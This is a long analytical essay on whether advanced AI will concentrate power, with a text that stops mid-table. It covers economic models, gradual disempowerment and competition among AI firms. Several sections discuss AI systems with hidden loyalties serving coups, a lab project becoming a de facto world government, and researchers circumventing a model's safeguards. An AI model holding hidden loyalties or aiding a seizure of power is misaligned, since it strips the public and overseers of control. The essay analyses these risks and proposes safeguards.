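In Carvalho's final scenario, a small elite lives in self-sufficient households. A family that owns a car factory might convert it to make robots, which would grow the family's food and clean its house. Since the family would sell nothing and pay no wages, the government would have no transactions to tax. This part of the argument is weak. A government could tax the land and the robots themselves, if it was strong enough to collect. Robots also need advanced chips, and Carvalho himself notes that one company in Taiwan makes 92 percent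 of them, using equipment that only one Dutch company supplies. Owners would therefore depend on each other long after they stopped depending on workers. He allows that they might trade only among themselves, which would be enough to exclude everyone else.

### Whether the rich would need customers

People often say that companies will have to keep the public prosperous because somebody must buy their products. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models this idea. People buy necessities first, then luxuries as their income allows. Each mass-produced good belongs to one "oligarch", who uses skilled workers to run production. AI replaces those workers, which cuts costs but wipes out the middle class that bought the luxuries. The oligarchs control policy. They can either adopt AI and pay everyone a basic income from a tax on profits,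 or block AI to keep the middle class.

If they adopt AI, the number of goods each person can afford is:

n = l / [c₀(1 − t) + c₁t]

Here l is what a person earns from unskilled work, c₀ is the price of each good, c₁ is the cost of making it with modern technology and t is the tax rate on profits. If l is 10, the price is 1 and the cost is 0.5, people buy 10 goods without a tax and 12 with a tax of one third. The maker of the twelfth good wants that tax because it would sell nothing otherwise. The maker of the fifth good wants no tax because it already sells to everyone.

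The result depends on how the oligarchs settle their differences. Saint-Paul finds that an oligarch who decides alone will generally choose AI, with just enough basic income for people to afford his product. He would block AI only if the state could not collect enough tax to fund that income. But if the oligarchs compete by paying politicians, the policy that gives them the highest total profit wins. In the example, they keep 5 units per person without the tax and 4 with it. The makers of necessities therefore outbid the others, and people get AI and no basic income.

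So the need for customers gives some owners a reason to support redistribution, but only because other owners pay part of the tax. That reason disappears under full automation. Workers in Saint-Paul's model still earn an unskilled wage, and if that wage fell to zero, the formula would give zero sales at any tax rate. Owners who wanted goods for themselves could have their machines make them directly.

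### Losing power with nobody taking it

Drago, Laine, Carvalho and Saint-Paul expect some group of people to be in charge, whether officials, company owners or rich families. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think perhaps nobody will be in charge. They argue that companies that keep humans making decisions will lose business to companies that let AI systems decide faster and more cheaply, and that governments face similar pressure from rival states. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, and each AI system may do exactly what its user asks, while people as a whole lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

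Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. Tax officials can be lenient, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and police forces have to avoid harming the communities from which they recruit. If AI took over this work, elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Voters would have trouble telling what their government was doing, let alone changing it.

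In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control less and less of what happens. Crime might fall and public services might improve. In absolute disempowerment, people could struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Owners of capital may not be safe either, since they too would hand their decisions to AI systems they could not understand.

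Redistribution would solve only part of this problem. Citizens who pay taxes have leverage over the state, but that leverage shifts to the state if they live on its payments instead. A basic income could therefore protect people from the market by making them more dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

The evidence for this account is thin. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge how much institutions depend on human participation, because nobody has seen institutions without it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is a weakness because building advanced AI takes functioning supply chains and stable governments. A society in serious decay might therefore be unable to keep replacing its people with AI.

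### Whether voters would act in time

People will still have votes when AI begins to replace workers on a large scale, and most soldiers will probably still be human. Some groups have already resisted automation. Dorrell reports that striking US dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment in 2024, though not a complete ban on automation. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. Senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. The economist Tyler Cowen expects a "massive fight" once AI visibly changes how people live.

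The dockworkers and screenwriters won because their employers still needed them. Their success suggests that leverage works while people have it. Proponents of this view would not deny that, but they worry about timing. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path, inspired by earlier economic simulations, on which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Voters on such a path would feel prosperous when they most needed to act. Carvalho adds that governments will be reluctant to slow AI down, because they have promised pensions and health care that they cannot pay for without faster growth.

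Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that if voters are about to lose their power to threaten rulers for good, they should insist on institutions that would be hard to undo, because a promise of future payments would be worth very little. But institutions also need defenders, and people with nothing left to withhold would find it much harder to defend them. The British parties of the 1860s could protect elections because they had organised large numbers of people who could cause trouble.

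### Divided elites and cheap concessions

Elites often disagree, and one faction may turn to the public for support. Acemoglu and Robinson list this among the rival explanations of why European countries extended the vote to more people. Such divisions could also protect people in an automated society, but only while their support was useful to a faction. A party needs voters as long as elections decide who governs, and a rebel general needs recruits as long as people do the fighting. Once neither is true, rival factions can fight or bargain without the public. Saint-Paul's oligarchs are divided throughout, and workers get nothing when the oligarchs lobby against each other.

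A more hopeful argument is that AI could make society so rich that rulers would hardly notice the cost of keeping everyone comfortable. Growth alone does not change the elite's choice in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because every term is a share of income. Growth would matter, however, if people were content with a fixed amount. In the earlier example, citizens received 16 units out of 100. If the economy grew tenfold and they still wanted only 16, the cost would fall to 1.6 percent of national income, and an elite with half of that income would choose repression only if it cost less than 3.2 percent of what it had. Redistribution is not that cheap yet. Dorrell cites International Monetary Fund researchers who modelled a 15 percent tax on capital income in Britain and found that it would destroy more than twice as much income as it raised.

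Even if concessions became cheap, they would protect people's incomes better than their votes. Acemoglu and Robinson note that when redistribution causes less waste, an elite can promise more of it and so avoid democratising. People might then live well under rulers they could not remove. If the people posed no threat, a purely selfish elite would not pay even 1.6 percent. Real elites are not purely selfish, and in a very rich society even small transfers would help people a lot. Carvalho doubts that such generosity would last, because he expects the rich to live increasingly apart from everyone else and to lose any sense of belonging to the same nation.

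## The view that whoever commands the most capable AI will rule

A ruler who could ignore the public would still need officials, soldiers and engineers, and any of them might refuse an order. Some researchers think AI could free rulers from this dependence too. Whoever commanded the most capable AI systems could then rule even if someone else owned them, and the owner would get little more than an income.

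### Workers who might not refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set out this argument in a 2025 paper. Their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that even dictators depend on other people's work, whereas AI systems that did the same work could all be loyal to one person.

Suppose an order needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the order goes instead to 1,000 copies of one AI model that also has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that none refuses is close to 99 percent. Real soldiers influence each other, so the gap is smaller in practice. But a leader still has to win soldiers over group by group, while whoever trains a model decides once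 for every copy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Exclusive access would make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would have weaker inspection tools than the people who built the systems.

Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, connects this argument to wealth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that a billionaire who wants a lot of work done today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do it, and that organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. AI has few of these limits, since anyone with enough money and computing power can run more copies. She therefore expects money to buy more power than it does now.

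Historical evidence for this view is limited. Mature democracies almost never have coups, as the 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges. AI could remove this protection if coups are rare because they need too many willing people, but it might change less if the reason is that citizens of rich democracies are used to settling disputes in courts and elections. Hadshar said that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at the level it had reached when she spoke.

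### Company leaders, heads of government and alliances

The leaders of an AI company see the most capable systems first and understand them best. But they have no army, and they live under a government that has one. Directors and shareholders may also restrain them, depending on who holds the votes.

A head of government starts with soldiers, police and legal authority, but usually has to get AI from companies. Hadshar notes that if such a leader demanded AI loyal to them personally, AI could already have replaced the civil servants and court employees who might have objected.

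An alliance would combine what each side has. In a hypothetical scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, the US government responds to Chinese competition by placing all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and its AI advisers. Three years later, the president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival. The council's models predict economic collapse if the merger fails, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. The executives could take over the council openly but don't need to, because the other members rely on Apex's systems to understand what is happening in the world.

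This scenario requires every official to depend on one AI supplier and nobody to get a second opinion from an independent system. That is a strong assumption while several companies sell comparable models, though a merger or a secret national project would make it easier to believe.

### Elections that decide little

Hadshar also imagines a future in which the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates tend to be people those companies like. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best state benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, what to invest in and what information people see.

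All votes could count equally in this scenario, but the public has lost control of the agenda, as in Dahl's association where only the largest property owners may propose anything. Hadshar thinks that even if everyone lived comfortably, such a society would be much worse than it could have been.

Rapid technological change could also weaken elections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. At that pace, a four-year term would contain more than 40 years of change, as if Americans had voted in 1984 and not again until the 2020s. Voters could still remove a government, but many of its decisions might be irreversible by then.

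### The first project to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would happen if one project built AGI long before anyone else. Somebody would have to decide what principles the AI follows and who may change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control both the AI and the later systems the AI helped build.

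If AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could become so capable that no other organisation could stop it. MacAskill calls the result a de facto world government. The project might give power back, for example by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice.

How much a head start is worth depends on the pace of progress. A simple formula for the leader's advantage is:

R = g^(sL)

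L is the lead in years, g is how much AI improves in a normal year, and s is how many times faster it improves once AI does the research. The formula assumes that rivals speed up only when they reach the same point, so the leader pulls away in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the best models were improving as if developers had used more than 30 times as much computing power each year to train them. With g set at 30, the advantage is:

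| Lead | At the normal pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | × 1.3 | × 17 |
| 3 months | × 2.3 | × 4,900 |
| 6 months | × 5.5 | × 24 million |

A short lead is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the worry, though people often cite it as one. But the figures in the right-hand column are probably far too high, because part of the thirtyfold growth came from larger training runs, and AI cannot produce chips and power stations ten times faster just by thinking faster. Better methods alone accounted for roughly ninefold growth a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would mean about 240 times the effective computing power, instead of 4,900 times. Even that advantage would not give the model's owner 240 times as much power over other people.

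MacAskill notes that rival countries could also threaten war, or cut off parts needed to make chips, unless the leader shared its models. He thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up governing, because its own government is much stronger, can watch it and can take it over. He presents all this as a possibility to take seriously and describes the note as closer to work in progress than a finished publication.

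### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The US government has shown that it can overrule an AI company. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards against being used for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

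Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two of its AI models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The department used export controls, which normally govern goods such as advanced chips, and it needed neither a public consultation nor a new law. Rozenshtein writes that no government had used such controls on access to an AI model before. He finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

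David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that the flaw could help someone build a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique and promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

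If Sacks's account is right, the case fits Dahl's definition of power unusually well. Anthropic kept Fable online after officials asked it to take it down, then complied within hours when they ordered it to. The company's owners kept all their shares but lost the use of their most valuable product.

The government had less power to make Anthropic do something than to make it stop. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, but Anthropic did not give in.

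Courts have since disagreed about these penalties. A California judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from carrying out some national-security work. A government that buys AI from a company shares the worry of a citizen who fears hidden loyalties, because neither can be sure whose wishes the model will follow.

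The June case supports MacAskill's view that a state can overpower a company, but only if the company still needs the state. Anthropic obeyed a letter, and it had customers, contracts and employees to lose and relied on courts to protect its property. The order, as Anthropic described it, also left American employees free to use the models, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about use inside a company.

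The government had its own reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This suggests that competition weakens both a government's and a company's control over a model.

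### From one order to a general power over releases

On June 2, ten days before the letter, an executive order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. After the letter, companies had good reason to volunteer. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

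Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the administration had still not published the rules by October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

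In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an earlier Center for American Progress article, Conner points out that under secret rules a government could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. He does not say that this has happened. But it would be an alliance of the kind Hadshar describes, and it would not require a council or a coup.

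### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI that puts the law above its user's orders. Such a system would refuse to help with a coup or to help build hidden loyalties into its successors. The uniformity that makes AI workers dangerous would then protect against these abuses, because every copy would refuse.

Law-following AI would replace only part of the protection that human refusal provides. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders that are legal but wrong, and a government with a loyal legislature can change the law. Somebody also has to decide what the law means when it is disputed. The Pentagon and Anthropic would probably still have quarrelled if Claude had followed the law perfectly, because they disagreed about uses that the law might allow.

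A second proposal is openness about whom a model serves. Developers would publish the rules they train a model to follow, and independent auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. This works best when no developer is far ahead of the auditors. It should also apply to a company's most senior executives, who are best placed to get around ordinary security.

Legislatures could demand information and set limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want them to hire enough technical experts to understand what AI projects are doing. Conner proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the decision. One bill would make developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days and give the department 48 hours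 to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They think the protections would still help, partly because no one can remove them all alone, and partly because people may consider seizing power only when they see a clear chance. They also argue that powerful people should want protections now, while none of them knows who would win.

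### One project or several

Researchers who share these worries disagree about how many AI projects there should be. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several independent groups have access to the best AI, that armies buy from more than one supplier, and that governments avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other dangers. Competitors can check each other's claims, and a customer who distrusts one model can consult another. But competition can push armies and companies to deploy systems before anyone has tested them properly.

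If the first project might become a world government, MacAskill thinks it is better for a coalition of democratic countries to run it, under temporary rules that they must renegotiate after some years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. He would not insist on including every country, because going from several hundred million people to all eight billion multiplies the number represented only about tenfold, while going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies it by a hundred million.

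This arithmetic shows why autocracy is the worst case, but it reveals little about how the coalition would treat the billions of people outside it. MacAskill wants countries outside the coalition to receive large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, partly so that they are not tempted to sabotage or attack the project. Such assurances would be hard to believe, because a coalition strong enough to govern the world would also be strong enough to break its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson's elites face the same problem when they offer money instead of votes.

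A government strong enough to restrain every AI company raises the same difficulty at home. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the administration applied its June controls selectively to a company it disliked, with no published criteria. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Even under fair rules, a government that keeps a model from the public but lets the developer and approved partners use it prevents some misuse while giving a small group the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

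## The view that competition and existing institutions will keep power spread

Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists doubt that AI will make anyone a ruler. They expect competition between companies to make AI cheap and widely available, and they expect organisations to adopt it slowly enough for courts, legislatures and voters to respond.

### How competition passes gains to users

Suppose it costs a seller $1 to have an AI model do a task. At a price of $1, buyers would want 12 million tasks a day, and each extra dollar on the price loses a million of them, so nobody buys at $13. In a standard economic model, where each seller decides how much to supply given what the others supply, the margin on each task is:

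margin = (13 − 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price | Margin | Tasks a day | Profit of all sellers | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $6 | 6 million | $36 million | $18 million |
| 2 | $5 | $4 | 8 million | $32 million | $32 million |
| 5 | $3 | $2 | 10 million | $20 million | $50 million |

Buyers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they did pay. To sell more, sellers have to accept a lower price on what they were already selling. A single seller bears all of that loss, but a seller with a fifth of the market bears only a fifth of it, so it has more reason to expand, and prices fall. If the models were identical and sellers competed directly on price, two sellers would be enough to push the price down to about $1.

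The table leaves out the cost of training a model, which limits how many sellers can survive. Two sellers would earn $16 million a day each, and three would earn $9 million each. If keeping a model competitive cost $10 million a day, only two sellers could survive. If that cost fell to $2.5 million, six could.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of its demand more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second track. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend toward natural monopoly, because these models are expensive to train and cheap to run.

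Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a high fixed cost creates a natural monopoly only if it is also high compared with the market. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and some people guessed that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. OpenAI was spending perhaps $5 billion on answering users' questions, and it expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because it counts a single training run and leaves out most research. Goldstein and Salib themselves attribute the leading companies' losses mainly to spending on research and growth. If a company has to keep up that spending to remain a leader, the spending is a fixed cost too.

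Their better argument is that latecomers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. If a model's prediction error falls with the 0.05 power of its training computing power, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power has an error only about 12 percent higher. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a model much better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also left out its research, and that anyone can now repeat the training without repeating the research.

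Epoch AI has also found that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months, so leading gets more expensive even as imitating gets cheaper. This suggests a market with a few leaders and many followers. A model that is nearly as good as the best is good enough for most office work, but it may not be good enough to break into a rival's computers or defend against someone who has the best one.

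A company could also build a monopoly through network effects, in which a product improves as more people use it. An AI company with more users collects more data, which could improve its model and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib think this effect matters little now, because developers improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Too much training on what users like can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became sycophantic. They acknowledge that user data could matter again, for instance if a model learned an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands.

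Finally, customers want different things. Some prefer Claude for writing code and others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, so one company is unlikely to win them all. But these preferences also weaken the case that competition will keep prices low, because a seller can charge loyal customers more.

Prices so far support Goldstein and Salib. In 2025 OpenAI's price for its leading model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), even though the newer model was better. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Barnett (2026) also sees strong rivalry among the large technology platforms and little basis yet for antitrust action. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* makes a similar case.

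Goldstein and Salib would therefore leave the market alone for now. They think the leading AI company should earn high profits for a few months, as a reward for innovation, before imitators compete those profits away. A lead of a few months gives a company little time to overcharge customers, but it could matter much more in a struggle for power if AI were improving itself quickly.

### Cheap AI with concentrated ownership

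Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which competition makes wealth more equal. World output grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy and each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profits to 1 percent of revenue, like those of a grocery chain. Each makes a profit of $100 billion, and their combined profit is about 0.06 percent of world output, so nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

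Those other people could still be a small group. Each company in the scenario pays out $9.9 trillion in costs. If $6 trillion of that went to the owners of chips, data centres and power stations, owners of capital would receive 61 percent of the revenue even though the AI company kept only 1 percent. Trammell and Patel's forecast that owners will receive nearly all income also does not depend on monopoly, because the usual formula for the capital share assumes competitive markets.

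Goldstein and Salib acknowledge part of this problem. They say the markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models, and that a monopolist in either could capture the gains. But they note that Google, AMD and Intel are challenging Nvidia in chips. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* adds that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over its customers' models.

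The same people may also own all the competitors. If 100 families owned the five sellers in the table, they would share $20 million a day however hard the companies competed. They would also have reason to prefer less competition, since a single seller would earn them $36 million a day. Low prices also help only people with money to spend, so cheap AI does little for someone who has lost a job to AI and has no other income. Goldstein and Salib favour spreading the gains widely in the long run, and they think taxes and regulation may do this better than new kinds of company. Their case therefore depends on voters being able to tax the owners.

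### Slow adoption, and capability without power

Voters may have decades to act if the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they think a new capability changes society only after companies have built products with it, people have learned to use them, and organisations have rearranged their work. Electric power hardly raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around production lines.

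Mistakes also make institutions cautious. The health-software company Epic built a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable AI system has little power if nobody gives it access to bank accounts, machinery or weapons. People can therefore let capabilities grow while limiting what each system can access, monitoring it and shutting it down automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems. Workers would then keep some leverage, because they could refuse to run the systems.

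This distinction is more reassuring about AI systems seizing power than about people using AI to seize it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, and they want policies to prevent such concentration. They also leave military AI, which is central to the worry about coups, out of their analysis. Their essay is therefore better evidence that societies will have time to act than that power will stay spread without action.

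The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters who expect much faster change, objects that the organisations that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military, which may adopt AI quickly even if hospitals are cautious. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies. If this is right, slow adoption elsewhere could make power less equal. A security agency that reorganised itself around AI in two years would gain a great advantage over courts and newspapers that took twenty.

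Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that having access to AI is different from relying on it. Most American doctors said they used AI, but many were using it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Those figures are old, and AI has improved a great deal since. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objected that nobody outside Google could check the claim, because the company had not released the full prompt, the code or the logs. But they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can do some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. Their 2025 essay had called unreliability a major barrier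 to useful agents, so this part of their case is now weaker.

Their forecast about jobs had held up better by then. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with it in May 2026, noting that unemployment was below 5 percent and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he warned that the first country with self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power. Employment figures would be of little use in predicting such an advantage.

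### Cheap models for small firms, citizens and watchdogs

Cheap AI could also give weaker groups abilities that only large organisations have had. A small firm could get legal and accounting work done without a department for each, and a local newspaper could search thousands of government contracts for signs of corruption.

Computer security offers a precedent. Free automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that these tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to get similar help from AI.

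People who hold this view would rather rely on competition and existing institutions than require licenses for AI models. They fear that licensing would permanently expand the government's power over what people may build and publish. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later corrected this mistake by reversing the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

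However, power is relative. If a newspaper and a ministry both get better AI, the ministry may still have far more computing power, files the newspaper cannot see, and control of the police. Cheap AI helps a watchdog most when its main problem is a shortage of skilled labour, and less when the government keeps the evidence secret or no court will act on it.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their approach needs many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide funding, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* presents a more hopeful view of crises, which can push Congress to act, as the pandemic did.

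### Rich democracies and the stakes of sharing

The political argument for optimism is that rich democracies almost never have coups and their elites are divided. A president, a rival party, several AI companies and the army would each lose if another took complete control, so each has a reason to help prevent that.

Growth might also make a seizure of power less tempting. Suppose every tenfold rise in income adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction. Plotters who succeed multiply their income by ten, and those who fail live on prison rations. If they now earn ten times the value of those rations, they have as much to lose as to gain, so a coup is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If everyone becomes 100 times richer but prison rations stay the same, plotters have three times as much to lose as to gain, and the chance must be above 75 percent. Sharing would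 also cost the rich a smaller part of their income if other people's demands did not grow with the economy.

Norway is an encouraging case because it was already a prosperous democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. But most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, as most people have in every other rich democracy so far. These countries' records therefore cannot show whether wealth would protect democracy once rulers no longer needed the people.

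The calculation about plotters is also incomplete. AI might raise a plot's chance of success from 10 percent to 90 percent, which would matter more than any increase in wealth. Some people want power or status for its own sake and never feel they have enough. Others might seize power because they fear a rival is about to. Divisions among elites help prevent a takeover only if no one gets far enough ahead to defeat or buy off the rest.

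### What would count as evidence against this view

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that a new breakthrough in AI should not by itself count against their view, because their argument is about what happens after a breakthrough. This makes their view hard to test by watching new models. They grant that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

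They also make testable predictions that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most for democracy, because if it is wrong, whoever has the best model could win votes from the people they mean to harm. Another warning sign would be AI spreading through high-stakes work faster than regulators could respond.

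Goldstein and Salib's argument would weaken if imitators fell years behind the leaders, or if user data became scarce and valuable. Rising prices and falling quality would be more direct evidence of market power.

The political argument is the hardest to test safely, because the decisive evidence would come only after people had lost their leverage, and they might not be able to regain it. An earlier sign would be whether governments still pass laws that the richest companies and people oppose.

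## Does money decide policy and elections?

In November 2026, California voters rejected a tax on billionaires after opponents spent $378 million against it. In the same election, voters in Washington and Colorado backed taxes on incomes above $1 million. Governments can evidently still tax rich people who object, at least sometimes. To measure how much influence the rich have in general, political scientists have compared what people at different incomes wanted with what the government later did.

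### Gilens and Page on 1,779 policies

Most of the debate goes back to *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Martin Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. The surveys used different income brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve to the answers to estimate support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles. The team then searched news reports and government records to see whether each change happened within four years.

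They also measured where powerful interest groups stood:

G = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same count for opponents. With two groups strongly in favour and none against, G is 1.1. With ten strongly in favour and none against, it is only 2.4, because Gilens assumed that each extra group adds less than the one before.

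Gilens and Page then fitted an equation of this form:

adoption = a + b₁C + b₂E + b₃G

C is support among average citizens and E is support among the affluent, both expressed as log-odds. The coefficient b₁ measures how much more likely a policy change becomes when average citizens support it more and the views of the affluent and the interest groups stay the same. Gilens and Page put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and corrected them for survey error.

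| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens appear to have a lot of influence when tested alone, but almost none remains once the model also includes the affluent and interest groups. The predicted chance that a policy is adopted rises from 18 to 45 percent as support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 percent, but stays at about 30 percent when support among average citizens rises by the same amount.

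Gilens and Page separately estimated the influence of business groups and of mass-membership groups, such as unions. The coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-membership groups. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group, but about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute.

Gilens and Page wrote that ordinary people often get what they want, but only because the affluent want it too. They did not use the word "oligarchy" for their result, though many journalists reported that the United States was one. The three measures in their equation together account for only 7.4 percent of the variation in outcomes. American government also resists change whoever asks for it. Even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43 percent of the time.

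### When the middle and the rich disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to ask how often the two groups want different things. Majorities of both were on the same side in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases, or 89.6 percent. That leaves 185 disagreements:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
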